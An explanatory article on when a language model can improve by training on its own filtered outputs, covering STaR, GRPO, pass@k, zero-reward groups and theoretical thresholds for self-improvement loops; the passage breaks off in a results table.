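# How capable a language model must be before it can improve by training on its own output

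## How a model can be trained on its own output

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers fit its parameters, which are numerical weights, to a very large body of writing, most of it by people. The model can then answer questions, write code or work through a sum by producing tokens, short pieces of text, one after another. Since at least 2022, researchers have also trained such models on their own output. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the interest in this approach in their survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. Expert-written training material is expensive and hard to produce in quantity, and human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches the level of the people who give it.

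Some models improve over several rounds of training on their own output, some stay the same and some get worse. Much of the research is therefore about what a model must already be able to do before this training helps it.

### Generate, select, train

A small model can be trained on its own answers to sums such as 47 + 38. The model makes ten attempts at the sum, with some randomness in the choice of each token so that the attempts differ. Each attempt has a line or two of working and a final number. In this example, two attempts end in 85. A short program compares the final numbers with an answer key, keeps the two attempts that match and discards the rest. Training then adjusts the parameters to make those two attempts, including their working, more probable. The process also covers a few thousand other sums, and in the next round the adjusted model attempts them all again. If three or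 four attempts in ten now end in the right number, the program keeps more attempts for the next round of training.

This is a self-training loop. The base model is the model before the first round, regardless of its earlier training. Its success rate on a problem is the probability that one sampled attempt is correct, which is about 0.2 for the sum above. The verifier determines which outputs the training reinforces. Here it is an answer key, but it can also be a program that runs code against tests, a vote among the model's answers, or the model itself.

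Yang and colleagues describe the loop as consisting of generation, reward and optimisation. They count it as a loop only if the updated model generates the next round's output, which excludes training once on a single filtered batch of model-written text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared the two approaches on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One trained the model on filtered attempts from its starting version, and the other on filtered attempts from the model as it changed. They performed similarly at first, but the second was later clearly better.

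Selecting which outputs to train on matters at least as much. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Nakamura and colleagues on OLMo-2, a family of open models, in which further training on the models' own text without careful filtering did not improve models of any size tested.

### How a kept answer changes the model

The simplest way to carry out the training step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts so that it becomes more likely to produce text like them. In the addition example, the chosen set contains the two correct attempts and leaves out the eight failures.

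Reinforcement learning can use the failures too. It gives each output a number, the reward, and changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an open recipe for training models after their initial training on text, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a checking function sets the reward. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, minus a penalty that grew as the model's output drifted from the starting model's. The paper describes the method as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping techniques.

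Many recent loops use a variant called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model answers each question several times (64 times in that paper). The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

score of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If a model makes ten attempts at a problem, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the other eight earn 0, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each correct attempt then scores +2 and each wrong one scores −0.5, so training raises the probability of each correct attempt strongly and lowers that of each wrong one more weakly. If all ten attempts fail or all ten succeed, every reward equals the mean and the attempts provide no training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from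 Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods because an attempt's score depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, a training method that needs only comparisons between answers. Given a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It was designed for human preferences, but in a self-training loop the verifier can supply the pairs instead, for example by pairing a correct sum with a wrong one.

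### Success over many attempts

One attempt per problem gives a poor picture of what a loop has to work with, because the loop samples many times and needs only some of the samples to be good. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and for a set of problems it is the average of that quantity. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, printed three programming problems on which their model Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, a hundred attempts at the hardest of these give a 39% chance of at least one working program. Very low rates are another matter. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, works out that a success rate of 1% yields a 92% chance of success within 256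 attempts, while a rate of 0.01% yields only 2.5%.

Nobody observes p directly. Chen and colleagues drew n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones and asked what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the ten sums with two correct, pass@3 comes to 53%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the simpler formula gives 49%, an instance of the bias that led them to use the longer one.

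*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how far apart the two ends of the scale can be, with results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on five benchmarks.

| | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.24% | 62.68% |
| After GRPO | 42.55% | 69.39% |

The base model failed all 32 attempts on more than a third of the problems. If every problem had the same 19% success rate, 32 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so the model's success rate must vary widely between problems. Training added 23 percentage points to the success rate with one attempt, but fewer than 7 with 32. Much of the gain therefore looks like greater reliability on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. Researchers use the term sharpening for training that moves probability onto answers the model could already produce,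 rather than adding new ones. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than this.

### Where the selection signal comes from

The best-known methods differ mainly in what serves as the verifier. In self-taught reasoning, the model writes out its working on problems with known answers, then trains on the working that ends in the right answer. In expert iteration, a slow search explores many continuations to find better ones than the model produces unaided, and the model trains on those. Self-play uses the outcome of a contest between copies or roles of one model, as when one role sets problems and another tries to solve them. A self-rewarding model grades its own answers, and the grades determine what it trains on. Self-distillation, in the sense most relevant here, trains a model to give without help the answers it gave with help, such as a document to consult, on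 the assumption that the helped answers are better.

Yang and colleagues sort these methods by whether people must supply both problems and answers, only problems, or neither. Self-taught reasoning needs both. Loops that train on the majority answer need only problems, and some recent self-play systems start with no data set. With less outside material, the model must do more of the verification itself, and its own errors can affect which outputs are selected.

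### Three questions inside one "threshold"

In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, harsimony (2022) gave an early informal account of when a model can improve by training on its own output. In the post's example, a model writes short stories, a filter picks the good ones, and the model trains on those. For this to work, the model must write good stories often enough and the filter must pick them out well. harsimony expected the returns to accelerate at first, because a better model writes more good stories, and then to level off where the filter can no longer tell good stories from very good ones.

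The writer Gwern replied that focusing on the filter was narrow, and that one should ask where new information comes from. A program that plays Go can improve for a very long time because the rules generate new information each time it plays. But a model can't learn the gender of a French noun through practice if its training text never hinted at it. On this view, training a model on its own majority answers brings out an ability it already had, and works only once.

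In their exchange, harsimony and Gwern touch on three separate questions, though people who discuss such loops often speak as if there were a single threshold of capability.

The zero-reward barrier is the state in which no sampled attempt succeeds, so training receives no signal. If all ten attempts at a sum fail, for example, none is kept for training and the parameters do not change. Where the barrier lies depends on the sampling budget as well as on the model. At a success rate of 0.005, ten attempts all fail about 95% of the time, and a hundred attempts all fail about 61% of the time. The training method also matters, because the barrier applies to methods that reward only the model's own successes. harsimony observed that a beginner who loses every game of Go to a superhuman opponent learns nothing from the results. Gwern answered that a method that can imitate the opponent's moves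 can learn from each of them, about 80 per game.

Filtering raises the proportion of correct outputs only if the verifier accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than incorrect ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Their difference, J = TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's index. If a faulty verifier looks at the ten sums and accepts one of the two correct attempts and four of the eight wrong ones, both rates are 0.5 and J is zero. One kept attempt in five is correct, the same proportion as before filtering. If the verifier accepts six of the wrong attempts instead, J falls to −0.25 and only one kept attempt in seven is correct. J is close to 1 with a sound answer key, so the problem matters mainly when the verifier is a vote or the model's own judgement.

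The third test is whether one round makes the next more productive. A loop can pass both earlier tests and still stop improving after two rounds. Saturation means that further rounds bring no gain. Collapse is worse, a lasting loss of accuracy or diversity caused by training on the model's own output. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that many self-play loops plateau or collapse within a few rounds because they produce more data without producing more that the model can learn from. They cite a system whose problem-setting role drifted towards trivial tasks such as f(x) = x. On their account, what a model can learn from depends on its size and computing budget. Data that is too simple has little structure to learn, and data that is too hard looks like noise to the model.

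### Capability has no single measure

A model's capability can be measured in several ways. Its size, usually counted in parameters, is the easiest measure to obtain but a poor guide to the others. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 300 million parameters, trained on code, solved 13.2% of their programming problems in one attempt, while GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4%. A larger model also does not necessarily gain more from training. In *Tulu 3*, reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter version, which had little left to gain on that test, stayed at 93.5%.

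Success rate is closer to what the loop needs, but it depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Yang gave a base model and its successor, trained with reinforcement learning, the same 1,000 problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. The base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts and the successor on 12.2%, and attempts cut off before reaching an answer counted as wrong. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the base model's figure fell to 5.6%, so part of its apparent weakness at mathematics came from the shorter limit.

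Judging skill can differ from both. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but Liu and colleagues expect the difference to be large in mathematics, minimal in correcting grammar, and possibly reversed in healthcare, where a model might answer better than it judges. One measure of this difference is the generation–verification gap, the accuracy gained by filtering or reweighting a model's outputs with a verifier's scores before any training. Codex-S, a version of Chen and colleagues' model with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. Chen and colleagues then drew a hundred attempts per problem. Accuracy rose to 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model itself gave the highest average probability, and to 77.5% when they picked one that passed the tests. The gap was therefore about 7 points with the model's own confidence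 as the verifier and about 40 with the tests.

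## Why the model must already succeed some of the time

A model can't train on its own correct attempts unless it produces some. How many it needs depends on the problems, how many attempts the developers can pay for, and whether they reward partial success. An early method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is a simple example of this requirement.

### The Self-Taught Reasoner

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with a base model, a large set of problems with known answers, and about ten worked examples. Each round had five steps:

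1. The model reads the worked examples and a new problem, then writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the key and keeps the attempt if they match.
3. If they do not match, the model gets the problem again with the correct answer as a hint, and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps this attempt too if it ends in the right answer.
4. The program deletes the hint, so that the kept text reads as though the model had solved the problem unaided.
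5. The researchers fine-tune the original base model on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 rationalization. One of their problems asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the correct answer, "grocery cart", as a hint, the model can write that the answer should be a place where groceries sit before checkout, and that a grocery cart is such a place. Without rationalization, the model learns nothing from the problems it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones.

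The base model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The simplest task was adding two numbers of one to five digits, column by column with the carries written out. Given only the worked examples, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. One round with rationalization raised its two-digit accuracy to 32%, and after 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of sums across all lengths. GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums with only their answers reached 76.3%.

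These models are long out of date, but how the loop started is still instructive. Each round drew 10,000 sums spread evenly over the five lengths, so about 2,000 were two-digit sums. The model solved less than 1% of those without a hint, or fewer than 20, so most of its early successes must have been one-digit sums. Without rationalization, the model did poorly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

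Showing the model the answer, which is called rationalization, helps only if the model can produce reasoning that leads to it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rationalization contributed 0.5% of the training problems, and final accuracy was 10.7% with it and 10.1% without it.

### Right answers by luck

Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the base model must already do better than blind guessing. That threshold can be very low. A blind guess is right half the time on a yes/no question, but only about 0.06% of the time on the sum of two three-digit numbers, which has 1,799 possible values.

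The difference matters because the answer key checks only the final answer, and a lucky guess passes along with the bad reasoning that came before it. Suppose that the model reasons soundly on a share s of its attempts and always gets those right, and that its other attempts hit the right answer with probability g. Then

share of kept attempts with sound reasoning = s / (s + (1 − s)g)

If a model reasons soundly once in a hundred attempts and otherwise guesses at random, sound reasoning accounts for 95% of its correct answers on three-digit sums, 5% on questions with five options and 2% on yes/no questions. Keeping only the attempts with correct answers therefore gives nearly clean training data for sums and nearly worthless data for yes/no questions. Zelikman and colleagues named yes/no decisions as a weakness of their method and left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

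The STaR results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, show that a model can improve by training on its own output even when many of its correct answers are lucky. GPT-J scored 20.9% when it answered directly, which is about chance, and 36.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first. By the formula, a little over half of the correct answers it reached with written reasoning would have had sound reasoning. The true share was probably lower, since simple word matching reaches about 30% on this test. STaR still raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to give the answers directly.

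Zelikman and colleagues found that trying again with more random sampling, to collect more correct attempts, made their models worse. It produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsensical. Later methods do sample many varied attempts at each problem, but usually from much stronger base models.

### When every attempt in a group fails

In its basic form, reinforcement learning updates the parameters by adding up one term for each attempt. Each term is the attempt's reward multiplied by the direction in parameter space that would make that attempt more probable. If every reward is zero, the sum is zero and the parameters don't change. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, makes no difference, because the average is also zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short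 proof, with the caution that other terms in the optimiser can still move the parameters. Those movements carry no information about which answers are correct.

When every attempt in a group fails, each scores zero, partly because GRPO compares attempts with the group's average. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect attempt to each group before taking the average, so the real failures all fall below the average and training makes each of them less probable. The model learns to avoid those failures but gets no hint of what to do instead, and a hard problem has a great many wrong answers.

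If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of k attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the pass@k formula. With eight attempts, about 7.7% of groups contain a success when the success rate is 1%, and about 0.8% do when it is 0.1%.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
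| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The more attempts a model makes at each problem, the lower the success rate it needs to learn from its own output. Raising the number of attempts per problem from eight to 512 lets a developer get a training signal from problems that the model solves about one-sixtieth as often.

A measured success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, unless the number of attempts is large. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a problem with a true success rate of 5%. About two-thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, yet 256 attempts would almost certainly include one. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so the true rate is almost never exactly zero, and a measured zero in practice means that successes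 are too rare to appear in the number of attempts made.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common. In a mathematics run with 16 attempts per question, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training and about 35% at the end. A run can still succeed if the model sometimes solves other problems. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. About 70% of the steps showed zero reward, and Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the rest. In another of Verma's runs, every attempt at every problem failed, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for all 156 steps.

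### How many successes a run needs

One successful group is rarely enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many are needed in a small text game. A player has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. The key works four times in five on most chests, but on a few only the hammer works, so the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games written out as text, which let them control how often the training games showed a player switching in time.

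When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, the key kept earning rewards, so training reduced the already small probability the models gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave the models that had seen 1 switch in 232 four or eight times the budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

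The best predictor was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, which the researchers computed from the base model before training. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning the switch, about 35 gave 50%, and about 80 gave 90%. Larger groups help only up to a point. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but the same number of attempts makes fewer groups, and a second success in the same group adds little.

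The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. There is also evidence that more attempts do not always help. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), where a model had to find small details in images, every attempt failed in 44.1% of groups during the first 50 steps, and progress soon stalled. Extra attempts on the harder problems did little to restart it.

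### Two experiments that began at zero

If developers can't increase the budget, they can change the reward or the problems. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested both in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a path-finding task. Ten branches, each with ten nodes, meet at a centre. The model gets a list of the connections and must write out the path from the centre to the end of one named branch. Their base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never solved the task.

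They tried four training methods:

- Plain reinforcement learning of the GRPO type rewards only the final path.
- VinePPO, a method for better credit assignment, scores each step of a solution. It samples continuations from before and after the step and compares how often they succeed.
- Progress rewards work in a similar way, with another model writing the continuations. They are meant to supply dense rewards, that is, feedback on every step.
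- Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards a set of attempts if at least one is right, to encourage diversity.

All four stayed at zero, but they all worked on a smaller version with three branches of three nodes, where the base model already succeeded about 20% of the time.

The step-by-step scores failed because, when no continuation ever reaches the goal, the success rate is zero both before and after a step, so the difference is also zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then let stronger models write the continuations. That produced non-zero scores on at least half of the steps, but the trained model's output decayed into repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too unlike the model in training. Best-of-N fine-tuning also led to repeated characters when its penalties for failure grew very large.

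Adding easier problems worked without changing the algorithm. When half the training problems had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the full-sized ones. But the easier problems had to require the same procedure. When they had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Neither mixture helped with the full task. Mixing all four sizes did help, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which size will work.

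A month earlier, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had reported that partial credit could also help a model improve from a success rate of zero. The model had to write programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, in a programming language the researchers had invented so that no model could have seen it. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem, and plain GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of its tests that it passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 1%, so they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

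The model may have occasionally succeeded during the long flat stretch. Each step used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.1%, too small to see on most charts, would have produced about 350 complete solutions over that time. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes the same long standstill and sudden jump on individual hard problems.

Feedback on partial progress failed in one experiment and worked in the other because it came from different sources. VinePPO computes its step scores from final successes, so the scores are all zero when the model never succeeds. A test suite gives a program credit for each test it passes, even if no program ever passes them all.

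### Does the floor give way or only move?

These results show that reinforcement learning can teach a model a task on which it fails 128 times out of 128, but they do not show a model learning without any success. In both cases the base model could already earn some rewards, either by solving smaller graphs or by passing some of the tests. Practice at that raised its success rate on the full task until it could learn from ordinary rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh say that their remedy relies on some success at the simpler problems.

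The failures support the same conclusion. When Sun and colleagues gave partial credit on a harder family of robot puzzles, the model's score rose slightly and levelled off, and no program passed all its tests. They also tried training the model on easier puzzles instead of giving partial credit. The target family involved finding one colour sequence inside another. Practice at matching colour patterns prepared the model for this, but practice at reading the colours as binary numbers did not, though those puzzles were about equally difficult.

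Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report a result in *POPE* that seems to contradict Prakash and Buvanesh. When they mixed easy mathematics problems with ones that their base model had failed 128 times, the model solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. They attribute this to interference, meaning that training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of the others. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one much more than a closely related one did. This may explain the apparent contradiction, since Prakash and Buvanesh's small and large graphs call for the same search, while two mathematics problems may have little in common.

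Qu and colleagues succeeded with a newer method related to rationalization. They gave the model the opening lines of a human solution, just enough for it to succeed at least once, and trained it on the hard problems both with and without this help. Some of the gain carried over to the problems without help. The base model's starting ability here was finishing a solution that someone else had begun.

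Other ways of lowering the success rate a model needs at the start also have drawbacks. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model has failed 64 times and rewrites them in easier formats such as multiple choice. This raises accuracy, but with fewer possible answers, the model also guesses correctly more often. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model gives partial credit for mathematical reasoning, which has no test suite. On problems that the base model mostly failed, training on the judge's scores without the answer key worked less well than training on the key.

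In all of these experiments, the model being trained had outside help from smaller graphs, test suites, human solutions or a judge. Without such help, training depends entirely on how often the base model already succeeds, unless the model can write suitable easier problems for itself.

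## How good the starting model must be, in theory

Two theories derive conditions that a base model must meet in loops where the answer key never errs. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, ask how reliable each step of the model's reasoning must be when the number of attempts is unlimited. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, ignore the steps and ask how often the final answer must be right when the number of problems is limited. (This is a different group from the Liu, Qi and colleagues who wrote about self-play.)

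### Measuring a step against chance

Chang and colleagues treat a solution as a chain of N steps. At each step, the model uses only the previous result to choose one of M possible results, only one of which is correct. For example, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 becomes 3 + 3 + 4, then 6 + 4, then 10, and each line contains everything needed for the next. The model trains on every solution whose last line matches the answer key, even if earlier lines are wrong. They assume that training makes the model reproduce the frequencies in that data exactly. Unlike in the original STaR method, the model gets no hints on problems it fails.

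A number δ (delta) places each step on a scale from random guessing to perfection:

probability of the correct result = δ + (1 − δ)/M

This is the accuracy of a model that computes the step correctly with probability δ and otherwise guesses at random. If δ is 0.1, accuracy is 55% when there are two possible results and about 11% when there are 64.

Each round of the loop changes δ at every step. The formula for step n is easiest to read in a form that Chang and colleagues use in their proof:

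1 − new δₙ = (1 − δₙ) × (1 − product of the other steps' δ) / (1 + (M − 1) × product of all the steps' δ)

The left side is the distance between step n and perfection after the round. How much that distance shrinks depends on how good the other steps are. The theorem has three cases:

- If every step starts above chance, both products are positive. Every step improves in every round, and the model approaches perfect reasoning.
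- If exactly one step starts at chance, the first round lifts that step above chance and leaves the others as they were. From the second round on, every step improves.
- If two or more steps start at chance, every product in the formula contains a zero. Nothing changes, however many rounds the loop runs.

When the model guesses at one step and is better than chance at the others, a correct guess makes a correct final answer more likely, so filtering by the answer key keeps correct guesses more often than incorrect ones. When the model guesses at two steps, the second guess makes the final answer equally likely to be correct whether the first guess was right or wrong. Correct and incorrect results then appear in the kept solutions in the same proportions as before filtering, so training on those solutions teaches the model nothing.

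Suppose a problem has three steps, each with 64 possible results, and δ is 0 at the first step and 0.2 at the other two. The first round raises the first step's δ to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which increases its accuracy from 1.6% to 5.5%.

This result refines the conclusion of Zelikman and colleagues that the base model must do better than blind guessing. In the theory,

final-answer accuracy = 1/M + (1 − 1/M) × product of all the steps' δ

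so one step at chance is enough to hold the final answers at chance. A loop can therefore start from a model whose final answers are no better than guesses, provided that only one step is responsible. If two steps are responsible, the final answers are exactly as poor and the loop never starts. A developer who measures only final answers can't tell these two models apart.

### Two errors can make a right answer

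The smallest example has two steps with two possible results each. A coin starts heads up or tails up. Ann turns it over, and then Ben turns it over. The model writes which side is up after each turn.

If the coin starts heads up, the correct solution is that it shows tails after Ann's turn and heads after Ben's. A model that wrongly writes heads after Ann's turn, and then wrongly writes that Ben's turn leaves it heads up, also gets the right final answer, because two errors always cancel in this puzzle. Its solution therefore passes a check against the answer key.

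At 55% accuracy per step, both steps are right in 30.25% of attempts and both are wrong in 20.25%. The filter keeps both groups, so both steps are right in about 60% of the kept solutions, and the model's accuracy per step rises to 60%. When the two steps are equally good, the general formula reduces to

new δ = 2δ / (1 + δ²)

which means that each round squares the odds of a correct step. A model that starts at 51% passes 99% after seven rounds, while one that starts at exactly 50% never moves.

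The theorem covers only δ ≥ 0, but the same arithmetic can be extended to a model below chance. At 45% accuracy, 30.25% of solutions contain two errors and only 20.25% are fully correct, so training on the kept solutions makes the model worse at each step.

| Rounds completed | Step accuracy, starting above chance | Step accuracy, starting below chance (extension) | Final-answer accuracy in both |
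|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | 72.1% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 92.5% |

The two models' final scores rise identically, reaching 92.5% on two-turn puzzles after four rounds. But one model has learned that turning a coin over changes which side is up, and the other has learned that it doesn't. The second model would answer only 4% of one-turn puzzles correctly.

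This hidden decline depends on how easily errors cancel. With three steps and two possible results, three errors give a wrong answer, and by the same formula a model that starts at 45% step accuracy drifts slowly back towards 50% and stalls. With two steps and 64 possible results, a second error rarely cancels the first. Step accuracy still falls towards zero, but final-answer accuracy stays at about 1.6%, so the decline would not look like success. The risk of a hidden decline is greatest in short problems with few possible answers, where lucky guesses also contaminate the training data most.

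Chang and colleagues prove that if a model starts above chance, solutions with wrong steps gradually disappear from the kept data. The proof assumes that each step depends only on the one before. They also work through the two-step example with a second step that can use the original question. Every kept solution ends in the right answer, so after one round the model has learned to go straight from the question to that answer, regardless of its first step. If it started at 55%, its first step improves to 60% and stays there. The filter then keeps every solution because all the final answers are right, even though 40% of the solutions still contain a wrong step.

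Ordinary language models do have access to the whole question, though Chang and colleagues argue that, in practice, a model's next step depends mostly on the last few steps. That may be true of a long calculation, but the proof that wrong steps disappear doesn't apply to a model that can work out the answer some other way.

### Tests with small language models

Chang and colleagues tested the theory on three small language models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini. They reset each model's parameters and trained it on deliberately noisy solutions so that they could choose δ for every step. The model could see only the previous step and choose only among valid results. The tests show whether real networks behave as the theory predicts when most of its assumptions hold, rather than how self-training works in normal use.

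One task was to pair up the digits of two three-digit binary strings, which has 64 possible results per step. The other was to convert a number from 0 to 7 into binary, which has eight. When accuracy on every step was above chance, final-answer accuracy rose roughly as the formula predicts, and results were similar for all three models. The share of kept solutions with wrong steps fell from round to round.

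All three models improved faster than the theory predicted. The theory assumes that a model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly, but these models gave the most common results higher probabilities than their frequencies in the data. Less randomness in sampling also sped up the improvement, and more randomness slowed it down.

The researchers used only GPT-2 for the other two cases. When it started at chance on the first step and at δ = 0.2 on the others, final-answer accuracy came close to the maximum, as the theorem predicts. When it started at chance on the first two steps, accuracy never got near the maximum, which also fits the theorem, but it did rise, whereas the theorem predicts no change.

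Chang and colleagues explain this rise by the same tendency to favour common results, which pushed the steps that began above chance towards perfection. That can't be the whole explanation, because by their own formula a single step at exactly chance keeps the final answers at chance, however good the other steps become. Both weak steps must therefore have moved at least slightly away from pure guessing. The two steps at chance held GPT-2 back, but under the theorem they should have stopped it completely.

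### The cost of a poor start

Chang and colleagues assume unlimited attempts, so a low success rate does no harm in their theory. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, count the attempts needed for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the final layer. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of answers the loop must check grows in proportion to 1/α.

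If a model guesses, α shrinks very quickly as responses get longer. With ten tokens and ten options for each, a blind guess is right once in ten billion attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, a method that checks only final answers needs a number of checks that grows exponentially with length. If a checker can confirm each token as the model writes it, the number grows roughly with the length times the number of options, which is about a hundred in this example, ignoring other factors. Such a checker must recognise a correct step by itself, unlike the step scores that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh.

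### How many correct answers a round needs

Liu and colleagues include the limit on data in their theory. In each round, the model attempts n problems once each and trains on its correct answers. If n were infinite, a single round would produce a perfect model, because the model would learn to give only correct answers. Real loops don't produce a perfect model in one round, so Liu and colleagues argue that any useful theory must account for the limited number of examples.

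If the current success rate is x, about n × x answers pass the filter. A model that learns from so few examples makes errors, and these shrink in proportion to 1/√(nx). A better model therefore produces more training examples, and more examples make the next model better still. With high probability, the success rate after a round is at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − a / (c × √n × √(x − b/√n))

The four constants describe the model and the problems:

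- γ is the share of problems on which the model may be far weaker than its average.
- c measures how evenly its successes are spread over the rest, and a higher value means a more even spread.
- a grows with the number of different models that training could produce.
- b allows for an unlucky round with few correct answers.

Setting γ and b to zero leaves a simpler version that shows how the guarantee behaves:

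F(x) = 1 − A/√x

A is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of problems halves it. The model is guaranteed to improve wherever F(x) is greater than x. That range lies between two fixed points, which are success rates where F(x) equals x.

| | Lower fixed point | Upper fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0.3 | about 11.5% | about 62% |
| A = 0.15 (four times as many problems) | about 2.4% | about 84% |

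With A = 0.3, a model that starts with a 20% success rate is guaranteed to reach at least 33% after one round, then 48%, 57% and 60%, and the guarantee levels off at 62%. For a model that starts at 10%, the guarantee drops to 5% after one round and then below zero, where it is meaningless. If A is above about 0.385, there are no fixed points and the theory guarantees no improvement from any starting point. Cutting the number of problems by 40% would raise A from 0.3 to that level.

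When A is small, the lower fixed point is close to A², which is proportional to 1/n. A loop with twice as many problems can therefore start from about half the success rate. The model needs roughly a fixed number of correct answers per round rather than a fixed success rate. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found something similar in their key-and-hammer game, where the expected number of groups with a success best predicted learning.

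The theory guarantees only that the new success rate is at least F(x), so a model below the lower fixed point might still improve, and a model can also pass the upper one. Nobody can calculate these points for a real model in advance, because A depends on how many different models training could produce, which is unknown. The values 0.3 and 0.15 are only illustrations.

### The same model on two kinds of problem

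Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of such a loop on six models, using two sets of mathematics problems. For the GSM8K word problems, they told the models to give the final number without written steps, which explains the low scores. The other set came from the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a large collection of school exercises.

| Model | GSM8K, before and after | Easy exercises, before and after |
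|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3.0% → 2.7% | 18.9% → 36.1% |
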